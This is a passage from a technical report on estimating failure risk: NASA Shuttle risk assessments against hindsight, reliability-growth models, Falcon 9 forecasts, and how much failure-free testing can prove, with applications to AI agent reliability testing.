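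These errors mostly make the calculated risk too low, but analysts can also overestimate it. Early in the Apollo programme, they chose cautious values for each subsystem, and multiplying those values together produced very poor odds of success. Paté-Cornell and Dillon say that these results, which later experience contradicted, helped turn NASA away from numerical risk assessment altogether.

### The Shuttle's estimates compared with hindsight

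| Date | Source of the estimate | Chance of losing the Shuttle per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 or 1982 | J. H. Wiggins Co., using engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | R. K. Weatherwax, making more use of data | about 1 in 35 |
| Reported in 1986 | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Reported in 1986 | Working engineers | about 1 in 100 |
| Late 1980s | Study for the Galileo space probe, ascent only | 1 in 78 |
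| 1995 | PRA of limited scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | Unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010 | Full PRAs, after the Columbia accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

Most of these figures come from Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, and from a longer version of the same paper. The two 1986 figures come from Feynman, and the Galileo figure from Paté-Cornell and Dillon. Benjamin and colleagues date the Wiggins estimate to 1982 but cite a report from July 1981. Both dates fall after the Shuttle's first flight, so even the earliest estimate in the table came slightly after it. For the 1995 study, The New York Times gave 1 in 145 instead of 1 in 131. Both could be right, because one may be the median and the other the mean of a skewed range of estimates.

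Teri Hamlin of NASA later recalculated the risk of earlier Shuttle flights by applying the latest PRA model, which incorporated 30 years of experience, to the Shuttle as it was at the time of each flight. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) gives a risk of 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 90 near the end of the programme. *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) reproduces a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16. Hamlin's lower figure of 1 in 12 for the first flight may reflect its ejection seats, which the published calculation takes into account.

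Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps. It barely changed over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with the main dangers. The redesign after the Challenger accident then cut it by about 40%, and other changes brought it down further. In the late 1990s it rose by about 80%. NASA had stopped using Freon to apply the fuel tank's insulating foam, to comply with a federal directive, and the new process unexpectedly caused more debris to hit the orbiter. The fixes after the Columbia accident cut the risk by about 35%. Those last two changes alone would leave the risk about 17% higher than before the rise (1.8 × 0.65 = 1.17).

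Feynman's account helps explain why 24 safe flights brought so little improvement. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters. Officials noted that the erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. The erosion was a warning about something nobody understood, but officials had counted it as evidence of safety.

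The retrospective figures are also calculations, and the Shuttle did better than they imply. At a risk of 1 in 10, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row is 0.9^24, or about 8%. The figures imply about 2.5 losses in the first 25 flights and at least 1.2 in the remaining 110, even if all of those had been as safe as the last ones. NASA lost two Shuttles in all. The early risk may well have been lower than 1 in 10, but management's figure was still far too low. If it had been right, the chance of any loss in the first 25 flights would have been 1 in 4,000.

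### How much risk is missing from the calculation?

Benjamin and colleagues tried to turn this history into a correction that other projects could use. They divided the total risk of a new system by its known risk, the part that a competent PRA would have found at the time. A ratio of 5 means the real risk was five times the calculated risk.

To estimate what the Shuttle's calculated risk would have been without the knowledge gained from the two accidents, Benjamin started from Hamlin's retrospective model and replaced the probabilities for launch debris and solid rocket motor failure with their much lower present-day values. This changed the calculated first-flight risk from 1 in 12 to 1 in 42, a ratio of about 3.5. Just before the Challenger accident the ratio was about 5, because some of the known risks had fallen by then while the hidden ones hadn't.

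| System | Ratio of total to known risk | Starting point for the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Delta rocket | about 1 | Failure record |
| Atlas rocket | about 3 | Failure record |
| Space Shuttle, just before the Challenger accident | about 5 | Retrospective PRA |
| Early Soyuz and Molniya rockets | about 10 | Failure record |
| Nuclear reactors | 4 to 10 | Core melts compared with a 1975 prediction |

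The older rockets never had a probabilistic risk assessment, so their known risk has to come from the later flight record. Benjamin and colleagues fitted one curve to the early failures of Soyuz and its close relative Molniya, and another to the known risk. The curves start at 0.72 and 0.073 respectively, which gives the ratio of about 10. Other analysts using different methods on the same data have obtained quite different early failure rates, some higher and some lower.

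The reactor figure is easier to check. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full PRA, predicted one core melt in 20,000 years of operation for an American commercial reactor. Reactors worldwide had run for a total of 15,080 years by the end of 2012, so the predicted rate implies about 0.75 accidents. There were three (Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima), or about one in 5,000 reactor-years, which is four times the predicted rate. The ratio of 10 comes from the first 4,000 reactor-years, which included two of the accidents.

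Benjamin and colleagues attribute only Fukushima to a known risk. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments misled the operators, a problem the 1975 study had not considered. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analyses didn't yet cover. If only Fukushima counts, the rate is one accident in about 15,000 reactor-years, close to the prediction. On this reading, the 1975 analysts missed the other two accidents but did well on the kinds they had listed, though a single accident is very little evidence that their estimates were good.

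Delta is the exception, with a ratio of about 1, because it was developed from an earlier rocket, Thor, whose failures had already exposed most of the hidden faults. Thor had failed on five of its ten launches in its first year, and Delta's builders replaced the parts that had proved unreliable. Delta's first launch still failed, but a ratio of 1 means only that the calculated risk is about right, and that risk may still be high.

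Benjamin and colleagues derive a scale of safety margins from these cases. They suggest doubling the calculated risk for a new system without much new technology, built under little time pressure by an organisation that puts safety first. They suggest multiplying the risk by five for a system with new technology, heavy schedule pressure and managers who rank cost at least as high as safety. This would turn a calculated risk of 1 in 100 into 1 in 20. Extreme haste can justify a factor of ten. They would drop the margin only after about 125 flights, and only if the risk had clearly levelled off.

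Feynman had used a simpler allowance for surprises in the Shuttle's main engines. The engines had failed seriously about 16 times in 250,000 seconds of running, with 13 of those failures in the first half. He guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds per flight, that is a risk of at least 1 in 500 per engine per flight, before adding the problems that engineers knew about but hadn't solved. His method bases the allowance on the system's own history of surprises, so it needs a long test record but no comparison with other programmes.

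### How far to trust the ratios

The ratios come from very few accidents. With three core melts, a 95% confidence interval for the reactor ratio runs from about 0.8 to 12, which just includes 1, the value it would have if the 1975 prediction were right. Three reactors melted down at Fukushima, but Benjamin and colleagues count them as one accident because they had one cause. Counting each reactor would raise the ratio from 4 to almost 7. The ratio of 10 depends on stopping the count soon after Chernobyl, and almost any record looks bad if it ends just after an accident. The prediction was also for American reactors, and two of the three accidents happened elsewhere.

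Selection is a more serious problem, because Benjamin and colleagues looked for programmes with a history of accidents or near misses. If 100 programmes each have a true risk of 1 in 100 per flight, about 22 of them will lose a vehicle within 25 flights. An analyst who studies only those 22 will find a failure rate of at least 1 in 25 in each, and will conclude that their PRAs were too low by a factor of four or more, even if every PRA gave the correct figure of 1 in 100.

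Selection can't explain the whole gap for the Shuttle, though, because the eroded seals were physical evidence of danger before the Challenger accident. Paté-Cornell and Dillon cite an analysis by Kaplan showing that the near misses before the accident could already have pointed to a much higher failure probability.

Each level of the scale of margins depends mainly on one or two programmes, and Benjamin and colleagues chose the explanations, such as haste or a rigid hierarchy, after the results were in. They present the scale as a rough guide and say that it applies only to a full PRA whose known risks match experience with similar systems. It is therefore reasonable to warn that a careful calculation may be too low by a factor of about two to ten, but there isn't enough evidence to choose between, say, four and six for a particular project.

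The 1983 estimate of 1 in 35 suggests that NASA could have recognised the Shuttle's early risk without hindsight. An Air Force or NASA manager could also have worked out a similar figure by hand from the record of solid rockets. Yet the Shuttle's programme manager, John Shannon, said of the early risk in 2011 that "there was no way to know at the time", in the newspaper report that Pearlman reproduced. NASA didn't accept such numbers. In a document of February 1985, which Feynman quotes, it argued that the chance of success on a crewed flight was "necessarily very close to 1.0". At a hearing in March 1986, officials of NASA and of a nuclear safety panel described their disagreement over the boosters as a matter of mathematical judgement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Estimate of Rocket Risk Disputed*.

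If the real risk was 1 in 10, management's estimate of 1 in 100,000 was too low by a factor of about 10,000. Managers could have raised their estimate to 1 in 35, a factor of almost 3,000, just by taking past failures seriously. Correcting the remaining factor of 3.5 may have required hindsight. That factor is similar to the ratios that Benjamin and colleagues found elsewhere. So a developer can avoid the largest errors by comparing the calculated total with the record of similar systems, such as the high failure rates of new rockets on their first flights, but should still expect the real risk to be a few times higher than a careful calculation shows.

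### Is PRA better at ranking risks?

Many defenders of PRA would accept most of this but reply that ranking the scenarios matters more than calculating the total. An unlisted scenario makes the total too low but doesn't change the order of the scenarios on the list, and engineers with a limited budget need to know which problem to fix first. The National Research Council took roughly this view in 1988. It urged NASA to adopt PRA as soon as possible so that managers would notice weaknesses, but warned against basing decisions on the numbers alone.

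A study of the Shuttle's heat shield in the early 1990s found that 15% of the tiles accounted for 85% of the risk from tile failure, so inspectors knew where to focus before each flight. This ranking of the tiles would be the same even if every probability in the study were too low by the same factor.

A ranking of risks becomes less reliable, however, when analysts underestimate one scenario much more than the others. After Benjamin removed the lessons of the accidents from the Space Shuttle's first-flight risk list, launch debris had a probability of 1 in 940 and solid-motor failure 1 in 1,500. Together they made up about 7% of the total risk, so an engineer working down that list would have started with other scenarios. With hindsight, these two scenarios, which destroyed Columbia and Challenger respectively, account for almost three-quarters of the first-flight risk.

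A ranking also has to reach people who can act on it. The heat-shield study had attributed part of the tile risk to insulation coming off the fuel tank, but Paté-Cornell and Dillon pointed out in 2001 that one NASA centre managed the tank and another managed the tiles. Two years later, insulating foam from the tank punctured the front edge of Columbia's wing, a part of the heat shield made of carbon panels instead of tiles.

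## How do reliability-growth models work, and what do they need?

Failures in testing and use expose some of the faults that a risk calculation missed, and engineers can then remove those faults. The resulting fall in the failure rate is called reliability growth, and a reliability-growth model is an equation that describes it. Engineers fit the equation to the failures recorded so far, then use it to estimate the current failure rate or forecast a later one.

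### Why early repairs help most

A new system usually contains many defects, and each causes failures at its own rate. The defects that cause failures most often tend to show up first, so engineers tend to repair them first. Most of the remaining defects cause failures only rarely, so they take longer to find, and removing one lowers the failure rate by less.

Suppose a program starts with 10 defects that each cause a failure about once in 100 hours of use, 100 that each cause one about once in 10,000 hours, and 1,000 that each cause one about once in a million hours. If programmers permanently repair each defect the first time it causes a failure, the expected results are as follows.

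| Hours of use | Defects repaired so far | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 9 hours |
| 1,000 | 21 | 100 hours |
| 10,000 | 83 | 210 hours |
| 100,000 | 205 | 1,100 hours |

The first 21 repairs cut the failure rate by a factor of 11, but the next 62 only halve it. The number of bugs fixed is therefore a poor measure of progress. After 100,000 hours, more than four-fifths of the original defects are still in the program.

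Edward Adams of IBM published the best-known evidence for this pattern in 1984. About a third of the defects he studied in IBM's software would each cause a problem only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. A user with one machine would probably never encounter such a defect, but it would appear about twice a year across 10,000 machines. Adams found that most of the benefit of repairs came from fixing a few frequent defects, which users encountered early in the software's life. Repairs could also introduce new errors. He concluded that once a program had been used for hundreds of months, a typical customer would do better to wait for a defect to cause trouble than to install every fix in advance.

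### Duane's line and the Crow-AMSAA model

The slowdown often follows a regular pattern. Duane (1964), in *Learning Curve Approach to Reliability Monitoring*, found that several complex machines improved at very similar rates during development. The machines included jet engines, aircraft generators and hydro-mechanical devices, according to Hall (2008), in *Methodology for Evaluating Reliability Growth Programs of Discrete Systems*. For each type, Duane plotted the average failure rate (failures so far divided by operating time so far) against operating time, with both axes on logarithmic scales. The points fell roughly on a straight line, so every tenfold increase in operating time cut the average failure rate by about the same factor.

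Larry Crow, who worked on reliability for the US Army's Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA), turned this pattern into a statistical model in the 1970s. In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures is

N(t) = λt^β

Here t is the total amount of use so far and N(t) is the number of failures expected by then. The scale parameter λ is the number expected in the first unit of use. If the growth parameter β is 1, the failure rate is constant. If β is below 1, the system is improving, and if it is above 1, the system is getting worse. The actual number of failures varies randomly around N(t), and the numbers in separate periods are independent.

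The current failure rate is the slope of this curve. JMP's statistical software documentation page *Crow AMSAA* (2026) gives it as λβt^(β−1), which is β times the average rate so far. If β is 0.6, a system that has failed 10 times in its first 1,000 hours has averaged one failure per 100 hours, but its current rate is one per 167 hours.

Ten times as much use multiplies the current failure rate by 10^(−0.4), cutting it to about 40% of its earlier value. Cutting it to a tenth takes 10^(1/0.4), or about 316, times as much use. For the system in the example, that means 316,000 hours, or 36 years of continuous running. It would also mean about 300 more failures, which a maker of office printers might accept but an airline couldn't.

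These figures are very sensitive to β. *Power law (Duane) model*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.6 for the growth slope, 1 − β, in industrial improvement tests. A tenfold cut in the failure rate takes 46 times as much use at a slope of 0.6, and more than 2,000 times as much at a slope of 0.3.

A short test record gives only an imprecise estimate of the slope. In a worked example, NIST takes eight failures in a 1,500-hour test, at 33, 76, 145, 347, 555, 811, 1,212 and 1,499 hours. The gaps between failures tend to lengthen. NIST estimates a slope of 0.437 and a current average of 333 hours between failures, compared with 187 hours over the whole test. But a system with a constant failure rate would show at least this much apparent improvement about 7% of the time. A 95% confidence interval for β, which is one minus the slope,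 runs from about 0.28 to 1.16, so the data are compatible with anything from very fast improvement to a slight decline.

The smooth curve is also a simplification. Reliability improves in steps, when engineers install a repair, and the improvement can stop. *Reliability Growth Modeling and Testing*, a NASA paper, reports that in more than two-thirds of systems, the failure rate falls at first and then stays constant. The Crow-AMSAA curve, by contrast, keeps falling for as long as use continues.

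### Does software run out of defects?

Some software models treat the supply of defects as limited. In the Jelinski-Moranda model, a program starts with a fixed but unknown number of defects, all equally likely to cause the next failure. Each repair lowers the failure rate by the same amount, and the last one makes the program perfect. The Goel-Okumoto model is a smooth version of the same idea, in which the expected number of failures by time t is

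m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt))

The parameter a is the expected number of failures the program will ever have, and b is the rate at which each remaining defect is found.

In the Musa-Okumoto model, the defects never run out. The failure rate after μ failures is λ₀e^(−φμ), where λ₀ is the initial rate and φ sets how much each repair lowers it. If φ is 0.05, each repair lowers the rate by about 5% of its current value, so the rate keeps falling but never reaches zero. The expected number of failures by time t is (1/φ) ln(1 + λ₀φt), which grows without limit.

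These models can all fit the same test record and still give very different forecasts. Suppose a program has failed 40 times in 1,000 hours of testing and now fails about once every 100 hours. If each model's curve matches both figures, the forecasts for continued testing and repair are as follows.

| Total hours | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Crow-AMSAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 failure per 100 hours | 1 per 100 hours | 1 per 100 hours |
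| 2,000 | 1 per 1,000 hours | 1 per 200 hours | 1 per 170 hours |
| 5,000 | 1 per 1.1 million hours | 1 per 490 hours | 1 per 330 hours |

The Goel-Okumoto curve leaves only about four defects to find after the first 1,000 hours, so the program soon becomes almost perfect. With the other two curves, it still fails every few weeks of continuous use, even after 5,000 hours.

Adams's data count against the optimistic Goel-Okumoto forecast. The predicted failure rate falls so fast mainly because the model gives every defect the same chance of appearing, whereas Adams found that defects differ enormously in how often they appear. The imaginary program also had a finite number of defects, 1,110, but it improved slowly because most of them were rare. A developer who wants to extrapolate should therefore compare several models rather than choose one just because it fits the test record well.

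Companies have used these models to decide when to release software. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, fitted them to system tests at Tandem Computers to predict how many defects would remain after release. But the National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of defence systems, concludes that such models have at best limited use for predicting the reliability of software still in development. One reason is that fixes sometimes add defects, which can raise the failure rate.

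### Growth curves for rockets

Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves to the early records of four launch programmes: Soyuz and Molniya, Atlas, Delta, and the Space Shuttle. The starting probabilities of loss ranged from 0.13 to 0.72, but the same rate of decline fitted all four. The probability after n flights was the starting value multiplied by e^(−0.018n), so it halved about every 40 flights. Benjamin and colleagues think the rates are similar because every programme had a policy of removing the cause of each unexpected failure as soon as it was known.

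The halving applies only to the period when hidden faults made up most of the risk. The known risks fell much more slowly, halving about every 116 flights for the Shuttle and every 770 for Soyuz and Molniya. For Soyuz and Molniya, the steep early curve meets the slower one after about 134 flights. An analyst who extended the early curve past that point would forecast far too few failures.

Even within the early period, the rule can fit a particular rocket poorly. Under the rule, the risk falls by more than a third over the Shuttle's first 25 flights, but in Hamlin's reconstruction, where the risk fell in steps, it hardly changed. The rule also doesn't match the first few flights of new rockets. Halving every 40 flights cuts the failure rate by about 2% per flight, but in Seradata's count the rate fell from 45% on first flights to 27% on second flights. A power law with a growth slope of 0.45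 comes closer, giving 33% on the second flight and 27% on the third. Some of the observed fall, however, came from weak rockets dropping out.

Everett and Dezfuli (2016), in *A Bayesian Approach to Reliability Growth Modeling Using the SpaceX Falcon 9*, used a power law to model the reliability of a single rocket. The Falcon 9 had made 18 successful flights before a failure in June 2015, which SpaceX traced to a faulty strut. The model gives the probability of failure on flight T as αT^(−s), where α is the probability on the first flight and s is the growth slope. A Bayesian calculation starts with a range of plausible values for each unknown, then gives more weight to those that fit the data. Everett and Dezfuli treated every α between 0 and 1 as equally likely. They allowed slopes from −0.5 to 1, where a negative slope means the rocket gets worse, and gave the most weight to values near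 0.45. They based the slope assumptions on NIST's typical range and on the records of the Shuttle, Atlas V and Delta IV.

The resulting forecast was a reliability of 93.8% on the 20th flight and 95% by the 40th. NASA wanted the chance of losing a crew during ascent to be no more than 1 in 1,000. If the capsule's escape system saved the crew in 85% of launch failures, the rocket would need a reliability of about 99.3% to meet that target. Everett and Dezfuli calculated that even if Falcon 9 never failed again, the average forecast wouldn't reach 99.3% until flight 129. They called such a run of successes unlikely.

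Most of the forecast improvement came from the initial assumptions. The 19 flights alone best fit a rocket that was becoming slightly less reliable, because the only failure was the most recent flight. Everett and Dezfuli acknowledge this, but argue that one late failure is weak evidence against the reliability growth seen in other rockets.

The unlikely run did happen, and Falcon 9 didn't fail in flight again until July 2024. By the end of November 2026, it had flown 688 times since the strut failure with only that one failure in flight, a success rate of 99.85%. SpaceX also lost a Falcon 9 and its satellite on the launch pad in September 2016, during preparations for a ground test. Counting that loss would lower the rate to 99.7%.

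At a constant reliability of 95%, the chance of no failures from flight 20 through flight 128 is 0.95^109, or about 0.4%. The forecast was less wrong than this suggests, because it covered a wide range, including a 5% chance that reliability was already above 99.1% on the 20th flight. At 99.1%, the chance of the same run is about 37%. Falcon 9 turned out to be near the optimistic end of the forecast's range.

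Changes to the rocket probably explain some of the difference. All but one of the 688 flights used versions that SpaceX introduced after the strut failure, so the forecast mostly covered vehicles that had not yet flown. The model has no term for a new version, which might be much better or worse than the one before it.

New versions of a system can bring new failures, as happened with Centaur, an American rocket upper stage. In *Reliability growth and the caveats of averaging*, Morse, Putney and Fragola compared Centaur's average failure rate over all flights with the rates for successive groups of flights. The overall average understated the risk of the first launches by a factor of almost 10 and overstated the risk of the last ones by a factor of more than 3, implying that the risk fell roughly thirtyfold. But several failures followed design changes made to improve the stage or fit it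 to a new rocket. Morse and colleagues found that each configuration had its own growth curve, and that the smooth curve for the whole family was an average of them.

Someone choosing an AI agent needs the failure rate of the version on sale, so developers should publish that rate and report any earlier versions separately. A failure rate averaged over a system's lifetime makes an improving system look worse than it is now, and it can hide the risk of a recent redesign.

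### What the models need

A growth curve needs a record of failures that uses the same definition of failure throughout. If a company stops counting errors that users can easily undo, the curve will drop even though the system has not improved.

A reliability-growth model also needs a measure of use, or exposure, for each period, because failure reports can double while the failure rate halves if use has quadrupled. Jones (2020), in *What do we know about software reliability?*, notes that most published software data include no such measure, and that Adams had one only because IBM charged customers by machine use.

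Conditions of use also have to stay much the same. The National Research Council gives the example of a system that engineers test and repair at low temperatures and then test at high ones, where it may fail more often even though it has fewer defects. Added functions can have the same effect. A system can also appear to improve because its users have learned to avoid its weaknesses. A manual from SaRS, Britain's Safety and Reliability Society, does not count this as reliability growth, because the design is no better. Both problems are likely with AI systems, whose users, tools and tasks can all change within months. For instance, anyone who fits a growth curve to self-driving cars' disengagements has to check whether the cars were still driving on similar roads.

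Finally, the repairs have to work without adding many new defects. Hall says reliability forecasts commonly use an average fix effectiveness of 0.80, meaning that a repair removes, on average, 80% of the failures from the cause it addresses. Engineers also leave some causes unrepaired, usually because of cost. In one of Hall's examples, a system starts with an average of 25 hours between failures, and its developers plan to address the causes of 95% of its failure rate. Even if testing reveals all of those causes, the repairs remove only 0.95 × 0.80, or 76%, of the failure rate. The average time between failures therefore can't exceed about 104 hours, however long the testing continues.

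Retraining a language model is a less precise repair than correcting a line of code, and it can make the model worse at other tasks. An analyst would therefore need to examine each version separately, as with Centaur.

The National Research Council's panel considers growth models reasonable for planning how much testing a project needs and, if their assumptions hold, for tracking progress. It doesn't support using them to forecast reliability without thorough validation, and it expects that validation would regularly show the models failing beyond the very near future. The Falcon 9 forecast was too pessimistic and the 40-flight rule would be too optimistic for a mature rocket, so an analyst can't correct for these errors simply by adding a margin in one direction.

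### Can growth in testing count before release?

A system that nobody has used yet has no failures in use, so a growth model has no data to fit a curve to. The simplest software formula, which subtracts the share of failed test runs from 1, gives a reliability of 100% after ten runs without a failure and also after 10,000. Data with no failures also can't determine β in the Crow-AMSAA model.

When an analyst lacks these values, ReliaSoft's *Reliability Growth and Repairable System Analysis Reference* suggests predicting the starting failure rate from the system's components and taking the growth slope from experience with similar equipment. This is another use of a reference class, and rocket engineers have several long records to choose from. In 2021, Hong and colleagues described existing analyses of AI reliability data as sparse. A slope of 0.45 for rockets gives a developer no good reason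 to expect the same slope for a new AI agent.

Development testing usually produces failures, and the developer can fit a curve to them. How well that curve predicts reliability after release depends mainly on how closely the tests resemble actual use. According to the National Research Council, early laboratory tests can give a much longer average time between failures than later field tests. The planners in Hall's example allow for this by expecting the average to drop 10%, from 90 hours at the end of development to 81 in realistic operational tests. They want 81 hours so that they can demonstrate the required 65 with 80% confidence. A 10% allowance may often be too small. The National Research Council reports that half of 52 major US defence systems assessed between 2006 and 2011 failed to meet their reliability thresholds.

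A developer can correct for a known difference between the mix of tasks in testing and the mix in use. Suppose an agent fails on 1 in 1,000 file-management tasks and 1 in 50 spreadsheet tasks. If 90% of the test tasks involve files, the failure rate in testing is about 0.3%. Customers who divide their use equally between the two will see a rate of about 1%, more than three times as high. Software engineers call a list of expected operations and their probabilities an operational profile. With this profile and a failure rate for each kind of task, the developer can recalculate the total for different groups of customers. The correction can't cover tasks that are missing from the tests.

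Engineers sometimes convert tests into an equivalent amount of real use. In *A Risk-Informed Decision-Making Methodology to Improve Liquid Rocket Engine Program Tradeoffs*, Strunz (2013) combines engine firings that differ from the actual mission by counting each as a multiple of a mission. This requires knowing which kinds of stress make an engine fail. It is hard to see how to do the same for an AI agent, because a deliberately difficult test prompt might reveal as much as a thousand ordinary requests, or it might reveal a problem that customers would never meet.

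Repeating the same tests can make reliability seem to grow when it hasn't. Conventional software normally gives the same result for the same input and state. If programmers keep fixing the errors found by a fixed set of tests, the failure rate on that set will eventually reach zero, but the defects it can't reveal will remain. A language model's answers may vary between runs, so its developer can learn a little more by repeating tests, but only about the same tasks. A falling failure rate is better evidence of growing reliability when each round of testing uses new tasks drawn from the expected use.

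When the tests are realistic and the tasks are new, the developer can reasonably use the failure rate at the end of testing as a starting estimate for release. The average over the whole test period would be the wrong estimate because it includes failures whose causes have since been fixed. The developer also cannot assume that the failure rate will keep falling after release, because further improvement depends on future failure reports from users and on the developer finding and fixing the causes.

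A developer who fixes the last known failures and releases the system immediately has not tested the version that customers receive. Lowering the estimated failure rate to reflect those fixes means guessing how well they worked. It is safer to stop changing the system and test the final version on new tasks. If it completes all of them, the strength of the reliability claim depends mainly on the number of tasks, and the growth curve for earlier versions adds little.

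## How much can failure-free testing prove before release?

A run of tests without a failure rules out high failure rates, but it can't show that the rate is zero. Claiming a lower rate requires more tests, and for AI systems with many users, the number required soon becomes very large.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on a fraction p of its tasks, and each failure is independent of the others. The chance that it completes n tasks in a row without failing is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

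(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It slightly overstates the bound for short runs, giving 30% after ten clean tasks instead of the exact 26%, but by 100 tasks the difference hardly matters. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The imaginary agent's developer therefore needs about 3,000 tasks without a deletion to claim fewer than one deletion in 1,000 tasks. The table shows how many failure-free tasks stronger claims require, and how many failures a day each claim would still allow if people used the system a billion times a day.

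| Claimed failure rate | Clean tasks needed | Failures allowed per day |
|---|---|---|
| below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 million |
| below 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 1,000 |
| below 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1 |

Most safety testing belongs in the first row. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that test sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while released models process billions a day. Failures that nobody saw during development are therefore likely to become prominent after release, as Rose (2026) points out in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*.

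A test strict enough to reject bad systems will also reject some good ones. An agent that fails once in 2,000 tasks on average fails half as often as the claim allows, but has only a 22% chance of completing 3,000 tasks without a failure. Even an agent that averages one failure in 10,000 tasks would fail at least once in the test about a quarter of the time. A developer can allow for this by planning a longer test that permits a failure or two. One failure in about 4,700 tasks, or two in about 6,300, supports the same claim as none in 3,000.

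Before testing starts, the developer has to choose the length of the test and the number of failures allowed. Suppose an agent fails once in 1,000 tasks on average, and after each failed run the developer makes a change that doesn't help and starts again. Each run of 3,000 tasks has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, so 14 attempts have about an even chance of producing at least one such run. If the developer reports only that run, the stated 95% confidence is wrong.

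### The 1993 arguments about very low failure rates

Aircraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a requirement that critical systems on airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

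In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, or an average of 10 billion hours between failures. A single copy on test would take over a million years, on average, to fail once. Ten thousand copies tested at the same time would take an average of 114 years to produce the first failure, and a statistically convincing test would take longer still.

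Butler and Finelli then tested whether a reliability-growth model could shorten the testing and found that it could not. They fitted the model to the debugging records of six programs and extended the curves to the required failure rate. Even if the curves stayed accurate that far, finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years of testing, depending on the program.

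Another possible shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the answer that most versions give. If each version is wrong on one input in a million, and the errors are independent, two versions will be wrong on the same input only about 3 times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes in the same difficult places. Butler and Finelli describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 versions of one program ran on a million inputs and failed together far more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

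Testing can't easily confirm that versions fail independently either. Suppose each version fails once in 10,000 hours and two fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failures. An engineer who then assumed independence would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

These arguments depend partly on how long testing takes, which an AI developer can shorten by running many copies of an agent at once. Butler and Finelli thought that the cost of fault-tolerant aircraft systems would rarely allow more than ten copies on test, but an AI developer can run many thousands. If a task takes ten minutes, 100,000 copies could finish 3 billion tasks in about seven months. That would be very expensive but physically possible.

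Checking the results of 3 billion tasks at one minute each would also take a person 5,700 years without a break, so the developer would need an automatic checker. If the checker misses half of all failures, the upper bound doubles, from 3/n to 6/n. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a retrospective on their earlier paper, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, but that confidence now depended more on whether the test equipment and the method of judging results could be trusted. They also denied having set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available.

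### What a clean record says about the next failure

Littlewood and Strigini also calculated how long a system with a clean record is likely to keep working. They represented a lack of prior knowledge by treating every failure rate as equally likely before the test. A system with failure rate λ survives t₀ hours with probability e^(−λt₀), so a clean run makes high rates less plausible. Averaging the chance of surviving another t hours over the rates, weighted in this way, gives

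t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the result is one half. So if we know only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing, it has an even chance of running for another 1,000 without failing. An agent that has completed 3,000 tasks without failing has an even chance of doing the same for the next 3,000, and a 10% chance for the next 27,000. A company that gives it 2,000 tasks a day has an even chance of seeing a failure within a day and a half.

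The exact figure depends on the prior used to represent ignorance, and Littlewood and Strigini admit that theirs is rather unrealistic. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives more weight to low failure rates and raises the chance from 50% to 71%. With either prior, failure-free testing is good evidence only about a future period of roughly the same length.

Prior confidence in the design can extend the forecast, but the forecast then depends mostly on that confidence and little on the test. Littlewood and Strigini consider an engineer who sees 1,000 hours without failure and concludes that the system has an even chance of lasting a million. In one of their examples, the engineer must already have put that chance at 46% before the test, so the 1,000 hours raised it by only four percentage points.

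A developer might base that prior confidence on the success of earlier projects. If a method has succeeded in all n earlier projects, and nothing else is known about it, the estimated chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Five successes therefore give only 86%. The estimate also assumes that the new project resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini found no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are.

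### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation normally needs a complete prior, meaning a probability for every possible failure rate. Engineers rarely know that much, and when tests produce few or no failures, the details they invent can decide the answer. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, use conservative Bayesian inference to avoid this. It needs only three inputs:

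- the design target, ε, which is the failure rate the engineers tried to achieve
- the prior confidence, θ, that the design meets this target
- a floor, which is the lowest failure rate that could be possible with current technology.

Many different priors are consistent with these inputs, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim. For a clean test, this prior puts probability θ on a failure rate exactly at the target and the rest on a rate only just worse than the claimed limit, p. A rate just above the limit is the hardest bad case for testing to rule out. After n clean miles or tasks, the confidence that the failure rate is no higher than p is

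θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

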